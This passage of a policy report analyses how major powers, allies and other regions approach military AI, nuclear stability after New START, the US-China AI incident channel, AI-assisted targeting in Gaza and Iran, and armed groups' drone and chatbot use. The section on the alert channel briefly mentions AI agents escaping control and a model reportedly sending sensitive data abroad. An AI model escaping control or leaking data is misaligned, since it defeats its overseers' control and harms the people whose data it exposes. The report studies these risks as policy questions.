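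Sun Xiaobo, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, repeated much of this to the First Committee in October 2026. According to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026), he set out four principles: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. Differentiated regulation seems to match the "tiered and categorized management" in the 2025 submission, meaning stricter rules for some uses than for others. Neither the article nor the submission specifies which uses would fall into the strictest tier.

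Sun also accused the United States of pursuing "absolute strategic superiority" through nuclear sharing, under which it bases nuclear weapons in allied countries, and extended deterrence, its promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons if necessary. The similar wording suggests that Beijing sees American AI as part of an older problem. Chinese leaders also have a political worry, as Brown reports that the country's spy chief warned in September 2026 that AI could fuel "cognitive" warfare against the government.

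The demand to renounce superiority would be hard to apply. China does not say how far ahead a country must be before its lead becomes "absolute", and a rival could not measure the lead because so much of it lies in software. Many armed forces also want AI because it might give them an advantage. Germany, a strong supporter of responsible use, says its forces are examining AI to gain "superiority in terms of information, decision-making and effectiveness". China's undersea sensor network would give it an advantage over American submarines in the western Pacific.

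| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated dangers | Loss of its AI lead; misuse of powerful models | Politically motivated rules; AI weapons reaching non-state actors | Rivals seeking superiority; an arms race |
| Own programmes | Rapid adoption of commercial AI; Golden Dome | Mass-produced attack drones; Poseidon | Undersea sensors; a growing nuclear force |
| New global rules | Opposed | Premature | In favour of a UN framework |
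| Preferred setting | Direct talks with China | Expert group on autonomous weapons; Disarmament Commission | The UN, as well as direct talks |

The American and Chinese positions conflict most directly over computing power. Washington sees its lead as protection, so it tries to slow China down. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Beijing sees such controls as the kind of pursuit of superiority it condemns. If China agreed to stop competing while the controls remained, it would be accepting second place.

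The United States and Russia voted together in 2025 but gave different reasons. Neither has refused all UN work on the subject. The UN's disarmament research institute opened a centre on AI, peace and security in summer 2026. According to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), the institute's director said that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all helped to pay for it. The centre brings experts together and is drafting voluntary guidelines for industry. Governments can support this work more easily than a negotiation because it doesn't commit them to anything.

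### Nuclear arsenals without limits

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It also allowed up to 18 inspections a year, but none took place after 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, ending the last agreed limits on the two largest arsenals. China has never accepted such limits. The Pentagon estimates that China had just over 600 warheads in 2024 and will have more than 1,000 by 2030. China has also built over 300 new missile silos.

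The end of the treaty makes AI more useful for watching a rival. Without inspectors or declared totals, each side depends more on satellites and intercepted signals, which software can search much faster than people can. Britain and France both mention monitoring arms control agreements as a benefit of military AI. But a program that counts missile trucks to check compliance could also help target them.

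Without agreed declarations of launcher totals, crisis stability improves but arms race stability suffers. A disarming strike is harder to plan, because an attacker that has located 400 launchers is less sure that it has found them all. Arms races become more likely because a cautious planner who can't verify a rival's total will assume a high one and build to match it.

China had good reason to worry about tracking software when its nuclear arsenal was small. Its build-up reduces the danger, because an attacker is less likely to destroy every launcher. But the new silos create a different risk. An enemy knows where they are, so China may want the option of launching their missiles on warning. It would then depend more on the accuracy of its warning software and on officers willing to question it.

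China's nuclear build-up means the United States has to prepare to deter two large nuclear powers at once. That strengthens the case for better surveillance and missile defence, and weakens the case for accepting limits on either. Russia has so many warheads that tracking software threatens it less on its own than when combined with accurate missiles and interceptors. This may be why Russia talks about missile defence much more than about AI.

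The three governments could have these reasons, but their public positions on AI show little sign of them. The American reversal came three months before New START expired, so a new president explains it better than the loss of the treaty. Russia sent its submission to the UN ten months before the treaty expired. China used the phrase "absolute military superiority" in April 2025 and again in October 2026, with no obvious change in between.

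### The US–China alert channel

On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" to the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent* that it would cover AI incidents that could affect national security. The proposal left out American export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The meeting was part of a round of trade talks, and China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' first AI dialogue under that arrangement (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

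China accepted within a week, and after Xi's visit to Washington both governments said on 26 September that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold further talks on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). On 10 November Bessent described it as a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents and said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

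The United States and China have agreed to create the channel but have not announced that it is working. As of mid-November, they had also not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The September talks covered AI agents that escape control, and groups that use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Brown reports that Bessent also pointed to an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. In his view, the incident helped convince Beijing of AI's power. None of these examples involves a military system. ABC News reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, which might be more useful if an American drone boat strayed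 into Chinese waters.

An alert channel could help most when one country suffers a cyberattack and can't tell whether another government ordered it or lost control of a program. Suppose the victim puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 50% and would retaliate if that chance rose above 60%, and that a guilty government would falsely report an accident 30% of the time. How much the victim learns from the channel then depends on how reliably a government would report a real accident.

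| Chance that an innocent government sends an alert | Chance of a deliberate attack, given an alert | Chance of a deliberate attack, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 88% |
| 40% | 43% | 54% |

In the first row, an alert strongly suggests an accident, so the victim holds back. But silence suggests guilt and raises the estimate well above 60%, which is dangerous if the other government is innocent and doesn't know what has happened. In the second row, innocent governments often fail to report, so neither an alert nor silence changes the victim's decision.

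Private companies build most advanced models, and anyone can run a downloaded model without telling the company that made it. If an incident involved a Chinese model on a server in a third country, Beijing could not report it unless somebody told Beijing first. The channel would therefore provide the least information about the freely available models that worry Bessent most. The two governments could improve it by requiring their AI companies to report serious incidents quickly, and by agreeing that a government's failure to report an incident does not prove intent.

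In a television interview on 20 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed at Shenzhen that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is broader than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is also looser. A general who approves an entire campaign is "involved" in it, even if software then chooses every target. Most crises begin with small incidents, which would probably not count as major operations. Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement.

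### Why allies favour responsible use

America's allies face a different problem from the three large powers. Germany, Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons and rely on extended deterrence. Britain and France have small nuclear arsenals and belong to NATO. Ukraine is fighting nuclear-armed Russia with American and European help, but has no alliance with the countries helping it. All six endorse human responsibility and existing international law in the Secretary-General's report, and none voted against the 2025 resolution.

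Lithuania, a NATO member that borders Russia, explains this position most plainly. It wants states to avoid excessive restrictions, "especially if irresponsible States refuse to accept any such constraints". Suppose a rule requires an hour of human review before each strike, and software could otherwise prepare one every ten minutes. Neither side gains if both obey, but if only the defender does, the attacker can strike six times as often. A country that depends on deterrence will therefore hesitate to accept a limit unless it can check that its opponent is obeying too, which is difficult when the limit applies to software. Rules on responsible use carry less of this risk, because the testing and operator training they call for also make a system work better.

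| Country | Source of nuclear protection | Emphasis in its submission |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Own weapons and NATO | Escalation at machine speed; new communication channels |
| France | Own weapons | Legal reviews and human control that leave capabilities intact |
| Germany | NATO | Human control; risks to strategic stability |
| Ukraine | None | Self-defence; hasty or hacked AI weapons |
| Japan | United States | Transparency; no stigma on particular technologies |
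| South Korea | United States | Gradual, non-binding rules; misuse by "irresponsible actors" |

Britain says the most about crises. It warns that AI will sharply reduce the time for decisions and that opaque systems will make it harder to judge an adversary's intentions. It suggests new communication channels, confidence-building measures and arms control agreements that reflect the effects of military AI. Its overall policy is still to adopt AI ambitiously, and it argues that global stability requires "ambitious, but responsible" development.

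France wants human control that does not restrict what a system can do, and opposes overly broad bans on research. One of its examples is the Oreille d'or ("golden ear") system, which sorts huge amounts of acoustic data so that operators can concentrate on the signals that matter. Such software could help France protect its own missile submarines or find another country's, which would give it a reason to resist wider limits.

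Germany is the most direct of the six about nuclear dangers. It warns that AI in nuclear command systems might have "serious repercussions for strategic stability or nuclear escalation", though it considers the debate to be at an early stage. Its position on autonomous weapons also shows that allies can support some restrictions. In the expert group on these weapons, Germany helps to coordinate countries that favour a two-tier approach, which would ban weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law and regulate the rest. Such a ban would do little to restrict a law-abiding ally, which could not lawfully use those weapons anyway.

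Deterrence only partly explains the allies' preference, since neutral Switzerland also wants principles for responsible use. Japan warns that criticism of particular technologies could discourage civilian innovation, and South Korea says that talking too much about risks could do the same. Both countries have large technology industries to protect. Allies also have diplomatic reasons. Germany was one of the main sponsors of the 2024 resolution, Ukraine co-sponsored it, and South Korea hosted the second summit on responsible military AI that year. All three had worked on a process that the United States supported until it changed its vote.

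### Russia and North Korea as neighbours

Russia shapes Ukraine's position more than it shapes any other country's. Ukraine says it uses military AI only in self-defence, and much of its list of risks reads like an account of the war. It warns that enemies can interfere with AI systems, and that armed forces can put immature software into weapons that then fail to identify their targets. It names "hasty integration" as a danger, even though it has the strongest reason of the six to deploy AI quickly. It also points out that no multilateral framework controls the spread of AI weapons. Ukraine is fighting a nuclear power but does not mention nuclear escalation, which is a less immediate threat to it than losing more territory.

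Finland has a long border with Russia, and its government writes at length about cyberattacks and disinformation that stop short of open war. Britain hopes AI could help detect such operations and identify who is behind them. For these countries, AI is already part of a conflict at too low a level for nuclear deterrence to work.

South Korea would have even less time to react to a North Korean missile than India and Pakistan would have to react to each other's. Pyongyang is about 195 kilometres from Seoul, and a simple formula puts a missile's flight time at a little over three minutes. South Korea's defence plans include the Kill Chain, a system for finding North Korean missiles and destroying them before launch if an attack seems imminent. AI could make the system more effective by recognising mobile launchers, but this would also give North Korea more reason to fire early. A 2022 North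 Korean law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces, though "automatic" does not necessarily mean that a machine would decide.

South Korea's submission calls binding rules premature and warns that "irresponsible actors" might use AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical or biological weapons, a description that fits North Korea well. It also insists on human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, in nearly the same words as the American, British and French commitment of 2022. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but it could be harmed if any state that has them makes a mistake.

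Japan does not name its three nuclear-armed neighbours, China, Russia and North Korea. It praises the 2022 commitment and asks the other nuclear-armed states to follow it. Its defence ministry has chosen seven areas for using AI, including target detection, intelligence, command and control, and uncrewed systems. The ministry says that people must remain involved. Japan also lists saving labour among the benefits of military AI, which matters because its population is shrinking.

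Extended deterrence is also where the allies' idea of stability conflicts most with China's. In his October statement, Sun called it a threat to strategic stability and criticised a senior Japanese official for suggesting that Japan should be free to discuss acquiring nuclear weapons. Yet Japan would have a stronger reason to discuss acquiring them if it lost confidence in American protection. American military AI that makes this protection more credible may therefore reduce one danger that worries Beijing while adding to its fear of American superiority.

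## The Middle East

Strategic stability theory assumes two rivals that each admit to having nuclear weapons and can retaliate with them. No pair of states in the Middle East fits this description. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Iran had an advanced enrichment programme but no bomb when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. They went to war with Iran again in February 2026, and American commanders credit AI with speeding up that second campaign. The region therefore offers some evidence on whether AI makes such attacks easier and what they achieve.

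### An undeclared arsenal and an unfinished bomb

Before June 2025 Iran was a nuclear threshold state, meaning it could have built a bomb soon after deciding to. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (Zimmt 2026), a paper for the Israeli institute INSS, estimates that Iran needed less than two weeks to enrich its uranium to weapons grade and was probably a few months from a first military nuclear capability. Iran's leaders expected this position to deter attacks without the consequences of building a bomb.

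Unlike a second-strike force, a threshold capability gives a rival a reason to attack early, because an unfinished weapon can't be used to retaliate and the rival loses its chance to stop it once the weapon is ready.

Scholars disagree about whether a nuclear threshold capability can deter at all. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann thinks it can if a state can produce the nuclear material, has a lot at stake, and its programme isn't unmistakably for weapons. Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, finds that Iran arguably met all three conditions and its enemies attacked anyway. Tristan Volpe's work suggests a reason. A state this close to a bomb can easily threaten to build one, but it struggles to convince others that it will hold back if they leave it alone.

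Iran also relied on missiles, drones and allied armed groups in other countries. According to Brewer, the groups let Iran strike its enemies far from its borders while denying involvement. They also link separate conflicts. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the fighting spread, and within a year Iran had attacked Israel directly. When one of these groups fires a drone, the victim has to guess whether Tehran ordered it, and a wrong guess could start a war between states.

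### What Egypt, Iran and Israel told the UN

All three governments contributed to the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI by April 2025, two months before the first attacks on Iran's nuclear sites.

Egypt favours a single UN process and wants it to address the use of AI in target selection, command and control, and offensive weapons before logistics, intelligence and surveillance, which it considers less disruptive. It worries about inadvertent escalation and about more autonomy in nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also wants to keep AI weapons away from armed groups, but rejects "discriminatory export controls" that would limit what developing countries can buy.

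Setting priorities makes sense, because a forum that discussed everything from fuel deliveries to nuclear command would probably achieve little. But Egypt's low ranking of surveillance fits badly in a region where the main nuclear danger is an attack on hidden sites. Software that finds a launcher or tunnel entrance makes such an attack possible, regardless of who then selects the target.

Iran objects to the phrase "responsible application" as abstract and open to political misuse, and proposes "peaceful application" instead. Its own term is not much more precise, since Iran says armed forces can also benefit peacefully from AI. Iran prefers legally binding agreements reached by consensus at the UN, although consensus would let Israel and the United States veto any rule meant to restrain them.

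Iran also called it premature to say that international law, including humanitarian law, fully applies to AI. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Iran's UN ambassador told the Security Council that the United States and Israel had used AI as "an instrument of aggression" in both wars. Iran's earlier position weakens this complaint, though Iran can fairly answer that attacking another state is illegal whatever software guides the missiles.

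Israel argues that AI could help armed forces obey humanitarian law and that governments should not stigmatise the technology. It favours gradual steps that balance military necessity against humanitarian concerns. These include legal reviews, a responsible chain of human command, and senior officials' supervision of the systems that could do the most harm. Israel's submission does not mention Gaza or nuclear weapons. The steps it proposes mostly concern how armed forces use AI once they are fighting, and a government could follow them all while waging a preventive war.

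Israel supported the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI but voted against the 2025 one, on which Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Israel and Iran made their submissions months before the 2025 vote, so they weren't explaining it. Israel also opposed the resolution on human control of nuclear command, and another that stressed the importance of Israel joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

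### Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

The Secretary-General's report does not include the views of Saudi Arabia or the UAE, but their votes and partnerships give some indication of their approach. In 2025, Saudi Arabia abstained on both the resolution on military AI and one on autonomous weapons. The UAE neither opposed nor abstained on either.

The UAE has tied part of its military AI work to the United States. In July 2026 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said the two countries would set up a joint unit, Task Force Talon Synapse, to develop military uses of AI (Stassis, 2026, *US Central Command, UAE to launch artifical intelligence task force*). It will have about 20 specialists in Abu Dhabi and concentrate on intelligence and infrastructure security (Ata, *Abu Dhabi to host new UAE-US military AI unit*). Better warning would help the UAE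 defend against missiles and drones, but in a war Iran might treat the unit as an American target.

Saudi Arabia has reportedly received more direct American help. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by a US Air Force officer, cites an account that Central Command used an AI targeting tool to help the Saudis find Houthi targets in Yemen.

In *The Strategic Imperative of Inclusion*, Soliman (2025) sees both countries as middle powers that invest in AI to influence global rules while keeping good relations with rival great powers. That may be true of their commercial investments, but both have worked closely with Washington on military AI.

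### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

For years, Israel has used software to combine intelligence and recommend targets, including two systems known as Gospel and Lavender. Its army has said publicly that Gospel helps it produce targets quickly and passes recommendations to a human analyst. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with six intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name. The army denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers are right, a person approved each strike but often had too little time to examine the evidence.

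American commanders have said more about the war that began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Journalists and analysts have supplied most of the detail about the systems his forces used. The main one, the Maven Smart System made by the American company Palantir, merges intelligence from many sources and ranks targets.

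| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| AI cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds | Cooper, on the record |
| AI cut the time to get threat warnings to aircrews from 20–30 minutes to two or three seconds | Head of US Air Force special operations, on the record |
| Anthropic's Claude model helped Maven to reason about intelligence | The Washington Institute, drawing on press commentary |
| Outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI led to the bombing of a girls' school in Minab | Press reports; the Pentagon has not published its findings |
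| The United States and Israel also used AI in the June 2025 attacks | Iran's UN ambassador |

The Minab strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor. It happened on the first day of the war. The attackers had chosen that day and could have prepared their first targets well in advance, so old information that nobody rechecked is a more convincing explanation than haste. Larry Lewis, a former American adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it simply copies existing procedures.

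The number of targets struck is also weaker evidence of AI's contribution than it seems. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) repeats a Washington Post report that AI helped American forces to strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After 38 days the total had passed 13,000, an average of about 325 a day after the first day. The drop suggests that preparation accounted for much of the opening rate.

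Speed matters more when commanders have to find new targets during the fighting. If a team needs half an hour to check a target properly, it can check 48 in a day. Even if software proposes targets faster, checking 1,000 new ones a day would still take 21 teams working around the clock.

An Iran-linked user tried to target American naval forces with the help of Claude, according to an Anthropic report described in CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

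### Whether AI makes preventive strikes easier

The inequality for sabotaging a rival's AI project, m > C / (s × L), also applies to bombing a nuclear programme. Here m is the chance that the programme leads to disaster, L is the loss if it does, C is what the attacker loses by attacking, and s is the share of the danger that the attack removes. AI could encourage attacks by lowering C or raising s.

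It probably lowered one part of C, since faster warnings make it safer to fly over Iran. The larger parts of C came from Iran's response. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still striking American forces in the region and some of the few oil tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump and his vice president acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's defeat in the November elections. In July, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Cooper told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment said that leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for victory.

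There is little sign that AI made the June 2025 attacks on Iran effective enough to eliminate its nuclear programme. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, does not know the exact location of another plant that Iran declared at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency also has not been able to verify what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

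Such a stockpile is much harder to find than a missile truck. If Iran keeps it as uranium hexafluoride, the usual form for enrichment, the material weighs about 650 kilograms and would fill about 130 litres without its containers, less than a bathtub. It can stay underground and, unlike a missile truck, never has to move or fire. Software might detect unusual traffic at a tunnel, but not what the trucks carry. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Washington recently offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's programme, so it evidently still hopes to learn things from human sources that its sensors can't detect.

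AI may therefore do more to make a preventive strike look easy than to make it succeed. Suppose L is 100 and a government expects C to be 10 and s to be 0.8. It will attack if it puts the chance of disaster above 12.5%. If C turns out to be 40 and s only 0.4, the threshold should have been 100%, and the attack was a mistake unless disaster was certain. A leader who has watched software produce a thousand targets could easily underestimate C and overestimate s in this way.

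The two wars are an imperfect test of this. The first was more clearly an attempt to stop a nuclear programme, but there is much better evidence that AI helped in the second, when the attackers mainly hit command posts, air defences, airfields, and missile and drone sites. Israel also planned preventive attacks long before it had AI tools, and bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

### Whether strikes stop a bomb or encourage one

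Bombing reduces a country's ability to build a nuclear weapon but may increase its desire for one. The chance of an Iranian bomb is the chance that Iran decides to build one multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. If the chance of a decision to build is 20% and the chance of success is 80%, the overall chance is 16%. An attack that halves the chance of success to 40% but raises the chance of a decision to build to 50% increases the overall chance to 20%. If Iran then rebuilds until its chance of success is 60% and still wants a bomb as much, the overall chance is 30%.

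The June 2025 strikes damaged Iran's enrichment program, but probably only temporarily. *Iran's War Doctrine After the 2025 Conflict With Israel*, published by the Riyadh institute Rasanah, estimates that they delayed enrichment by months, possibly two years, without destroying Iran's knowledge or its stockpile. Zimmt adds that Iran kept at least several hundred advanced centrifuges.

Several signs suggest that w has risen. In September 2025, 71 members of Iran's parliament called for nuclear weapons. A month later Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the supreme leader and a former defence minister, said that Iran should have acquired them in the 1990s. By November 2026 members of the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, had joined calls to reconsider membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian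 state television channel. Zamirirad (2026), in *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel*, describes a shift from "calculated latency" to "calculated ambiguity", which would mean leaving enemies unsure what Iran has.

This movement began before the attacks. Dozens of members of parliament asked for a change of policy in October 2024, when Iran's armed allies were losing ground. That same month a senior adviser, Kamal Kharrazi, said that only the supreme leader's position kept Iran from making a bomb. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, considered nuclear weapons forbidden by Islamic law. The United States and Israel killed him on the first day of the 2026 war, in strikes that O'Connor says Maven supported. Sharifi writes in *Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear Bomb* that his death has weakened the political taboo against a bomb. If so, one of the campaign's most successful strikes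 removed a major restraint on the programme.

Other Iranians doubt that a bomb would protect them. They point out that India and Pakistan still fight each other, and that Iran attacked Israel twice in 2024 despite Israel's presumed nuclear arsenal. Some now see control of the Strait of Hormuz as a more useful deterrent. In August 2026 Zimmt judged the debate unresolved and warned that some of the doubters may be covering for a secret weapons effort.

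Zimmt wants Israel and the United States to convince Tehran that building a bomb would endanger the regime. There is some evidence that such a threat can work, because fear of war is the most likely reason Khamenei did not order a bomb before June 2025. But the threat restrains Iran only while Iran believes that not building a bomb will prevent an attack, and it has now been attacked twice without having built one.

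The strikes also made Iran's nuclear programme harder to monitor. Inspectors had planned to visit the Isfahan plant on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. They would normally check highly enriched uranium every month, but since the bombing began Iran has admitted them only to its nuclear power station at Bushehr. Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that talks on inspections could not go ahead while the American president was threatening new attacks. As with the Russian and American arsenals after New START, the loss of inspections leaves Israel and the United States more dependent on satellites, informants and software for their estimates.

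## Africa, Latin America, South-East Asia and the Pacific

Few countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed enemy sent their views to the UN Secretary-General for his 2025 report on military AI. The best guide to what those countries think is the regional consultations that UNIDIR ran in 2024 and 2025.

### The consultations and their limits

Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands convened the 2025 meetings ahead of the third summit on responsible military AI, held in Spain in February 2026. Officials compared national policies, discussed risks and joined people from companies, universities and campaign groups in an exercise on buying AI systems. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR attended all the meetings in both years and wrote the summaries.

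| Region in 2025 | Place and date | Emphasis in 2025 | Emphasis in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | Seoul, 20–21 May | No single priority reported | Misuse, humanitarian harm, or nuclear and regional stability, depending on the state |
| Europe and North America | Geneva and online, 5 June | Fast development, spurred by the war in Ukraine | Divided over binding rules |
| West Asia and the Middle East | Islamabad, 17–18 June | AI and nuclear weapons | Armed groups and how to hold them to account (different grouping of countries) |
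| Africa | Nairobi, 27–28 August | Armed groups | Local conditions; divided over nuclear command |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | New York and online, 8–9 December | Talks should focus on risks | Armed groups and organised crime |

In 2025 the regions differed in emphasis, but participants in all of them worried about armed groups. Afina attributes almost no opinion to a named government. She writes of "a number of" participants or "many states" without giving a count, and readers can't tell whether a diplomat or an army officer was speaking. The hosts chose whom to invite, and some governments asked how they chose.

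The nuclear emphasis at Islamabad may reflect the participants and recent events more than any change in states' views since 2024. Pakistan, the co-host, has campaigned for years to link the issues of AI and nuclear weapons. The meeting opened five weeks after Pakistan's ceasefire with India and four days after Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The group of countries was also different. Afina's *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* describes the 2024 round, in which the Middle East met in Istanbul with south-eastern Europe, the South Caucasus and Central Asia, and armed groups were a shared concern.

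In the earlier round, governments within the same region also disagreed. Some African governments wanted to prioritise the danger of AI in nuclear command, while others thought it less relevant to Africa. In Asia, some prioritised strategic stability and others the risk of criminals and terrorists acquiring the technology.

### How armed groups in Africa get drones and AI

In 2024 Afina cited an estimate of more than 30 armed conflicts in Africa involving non-state groups. For a government fighting such a group, the urgent question about military AI is whether the group will have it too.

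UNIDIR's *The Use of Uncrewed Aerial Systems by Non-State Armed Groups* (2024) covered groups in Somalia, Mozambique, Nigeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Drone use has since grown fastest in the Sahel. In September 2023 JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, dropped two home-made bombs from a small drone in central Mali, but neither exploded. By mid-November 2026 it had carried out 187 drone attacks, or about five a month, according to conflict data cited in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which operates mainly in Nigeria, had carried out 15 since 2024.

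Experts told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that the groups buy commercial models, smuggle them into the desert and refit them. The groups also get skills from abroad. A spokesman for the Azawad Liberation Front, a Tuareg-led separatist group in Mali, said that Ukrainians had trained its members for 30 days outside Mali in 2023. Ukraine would have a motive, because Russian forces fight on the Malian government's side, but it rejects accusations that it supports illegal armed groups. UN experts reported that Islamic State had sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to its West African branches.

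These drones weaken a government's authority because armies in the Sahel relied on aircraft to protect and supply remote garrisons. In April 2026 JNIM and the separatists jointly attacked Mali's army and its Russian allies with piloted attack drones, and the separatists said they had retaken the city of Kidal. Shooting the drones down is expensive. Ukraine's $3,000 interceptors save money against a $30,000 drone, but not against one that costs $500. If an interceptor works one time in three, stopping a $500 drone costs $9,000 on average, or 18 times its price. Jamming the radio link is cheaper, but *Ai-enabled purple teaming for counter-drone security in Sahel* (Milnes, 2026) reports that groups in the region now also fly drones on fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't stop. *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen, 2026) concludes that governments will need several layers of defence.

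The insurgents also have supply problems. Heat, sand and failing batteries destroy drones, and Le Point's *Conflits au Sahel* (2026) reports Milnes's view that the groups struggle to replace each one they lose. Drones are also only one factor in the insurgency. ACLED, which collects data on political violence, found that clashes between jihadist groups and African state forces rose by 42% between 2024 and 2025, and attributes the rise partly to the governments' own operations.

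People steer most of these drones, and there is little public evidence that AI guides any of them. Milnes mentions a swarm of 25, but flying 25 drones at once does not require AI. An analyst quoted in Al Jazeera's *Are drones, AI making it harder to fight armed groups* said that groups in the Sahel use offline AI models to help drones avoid detection and jamming, and to produce training material and propaganda. If so, the companies that made the models cannot cut these groups off by closing their accounts.

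The evidence is better for chatbots. Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram's two factions, one of which is ISWAP, in north-east Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she found both factions used AI for help with weapons, planning, secrecy and reviewing past operations. Juelich said in AFP's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* that they had set up dedicated AI units. One former fighter described foreign trainers demonstrating a chatbot to the leaders on a big screen. Another said ISWAP had learned from AI-assisted analysis to attack with smaller, better-coordinated units, according to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*.

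An experienced instructor could have given the same advice about smaller units, so the interviews are better evidence that the factions used AI than that it made them stronger. The record of drone attacks is another reason for caution. ISWAP, for which the evidence of AI use is best, has carried out few, while JNIM has carried out the most, and the evidence that it uses AI is thin. African governments have good reason to worry about both technologies, but most of the damage they can document so far comes from cheap drones.

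African governments want a joint response. In 2024 many were waiting for the African Union's continental AI strategy, adopted that June, before finishing their own strategies. They generally preferred a regional agreement with detailed rules to a global one, which they thought would have to stay general. The African Union also has an AI working group, though its work is not specifically military.

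### Policing and disarmament in Latin America

Latin American participants told UNIDIR that their region has no conflict between states. Wars between neighbours are rare there, and the last was in 1995, when Ecuador and Peru fought over their border for a few weeks. But the region is still exposed to force from outside. In January 2026, a month after the consultation, American troops seized Venezuela's president.

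Latin American armies spend much of their time on internal security, disaster relief and building airports, and Costa Rica has no army. UNIDIR therefore widened its meetings in the region in both years to include police and border forces. This changes which law matters most, because humanitarian law applies in armed conflict, while a police operation against a gang usually falls under human rights law. Human rights law restricts lethal force much more tightly, so software that helps soldiers pick targets in a war could be unlawful if the same soldiers used it in such an operation.

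It also explains why many of these governments wanted the talks to focus on risks. They welcomed AI for logistics, disaster relief and protecting civilians. Several objected to listing greater lethality among the "opportunities" of responsible AI, because they thought it contradicted the word "responsible". Some governments in other regions argued that adopting AI was the responsible course, given how wars are now fought.

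Latin American states are less united on rules. In 2024 Afina found that Brazil, Chile and Mexico emphasised legal requirements and technical solutions, while Costa Rica emphasised a political process to produce new norms. Other governments wanted regulation but feared that a ban would limit their ability to fight gangs that use AI.

The 2024 summit on responsible military AI produced a document, the Blueprint for Action, that called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. A number of Latin American states feared that such wording could make the weapons seem legitimate, since a rule about who may decide to use them implies that using them can be acceptable. This was one reason why some did not endorse the document. These states take nuclear war seriously. They want to abolish the weapons, and suspect that rules for managing them more safely would help to keep them in existence.

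### Nuclear-weapon-free zones

Latin America's position goes back to the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which created the first nuclear-weapon-free zone in an inhabited region. Members of a zone agree not to make, acquire or test nuclear weapons, or let anyone station them on their territory. In a protocol, they ask the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to promise not to attack them with nuclear weapons. Some of these five ratified the protocols with reservations.

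| Treaty | Region | Opened for signature | Promises by the five nuclear powers |
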